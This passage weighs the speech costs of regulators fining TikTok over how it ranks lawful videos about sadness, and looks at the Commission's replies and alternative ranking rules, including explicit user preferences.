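A regulator that can fine a platform over how it ranks lawful videos has some power over lawful speech. If TikTok responds to the Commission by showing fewer videos about sadness, someone who makes videos about living with depression could lose much of their audience, even if their videos break no law and none of TikTok's rules. A company facing a large fine may also demote more videos than it needs to, including some that help people.

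Commission officials reply that their concern is the effect of seeing hundreds of similar videos, and that the case is not about removing content. They deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. TikTok already decides which lawful videos people see, and it would keep that power if regulators did nothing.

This answers the charge that the Commission wants to ban lawful speech, but not the worry that lawful speech will reach fewer people. A creator who depends on the feed loses viewers whether TikTok deletes a video or stops recommending it. The Commission also keeps its testing methods secret so platforms can't game them, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether it has treated a topic fairly.

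A rule limiting repetition on every topic would avoid singling out sadness, but it would annoy people who want to watch only football. Ranking by explicit preferences seems better, since users would choose the topics and the regulator would only restrict how the platform infers their interests. It works less well for a user with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. Respecting that request and protecting the user's health require different rankings, and the regulator would have to decide which matters more.
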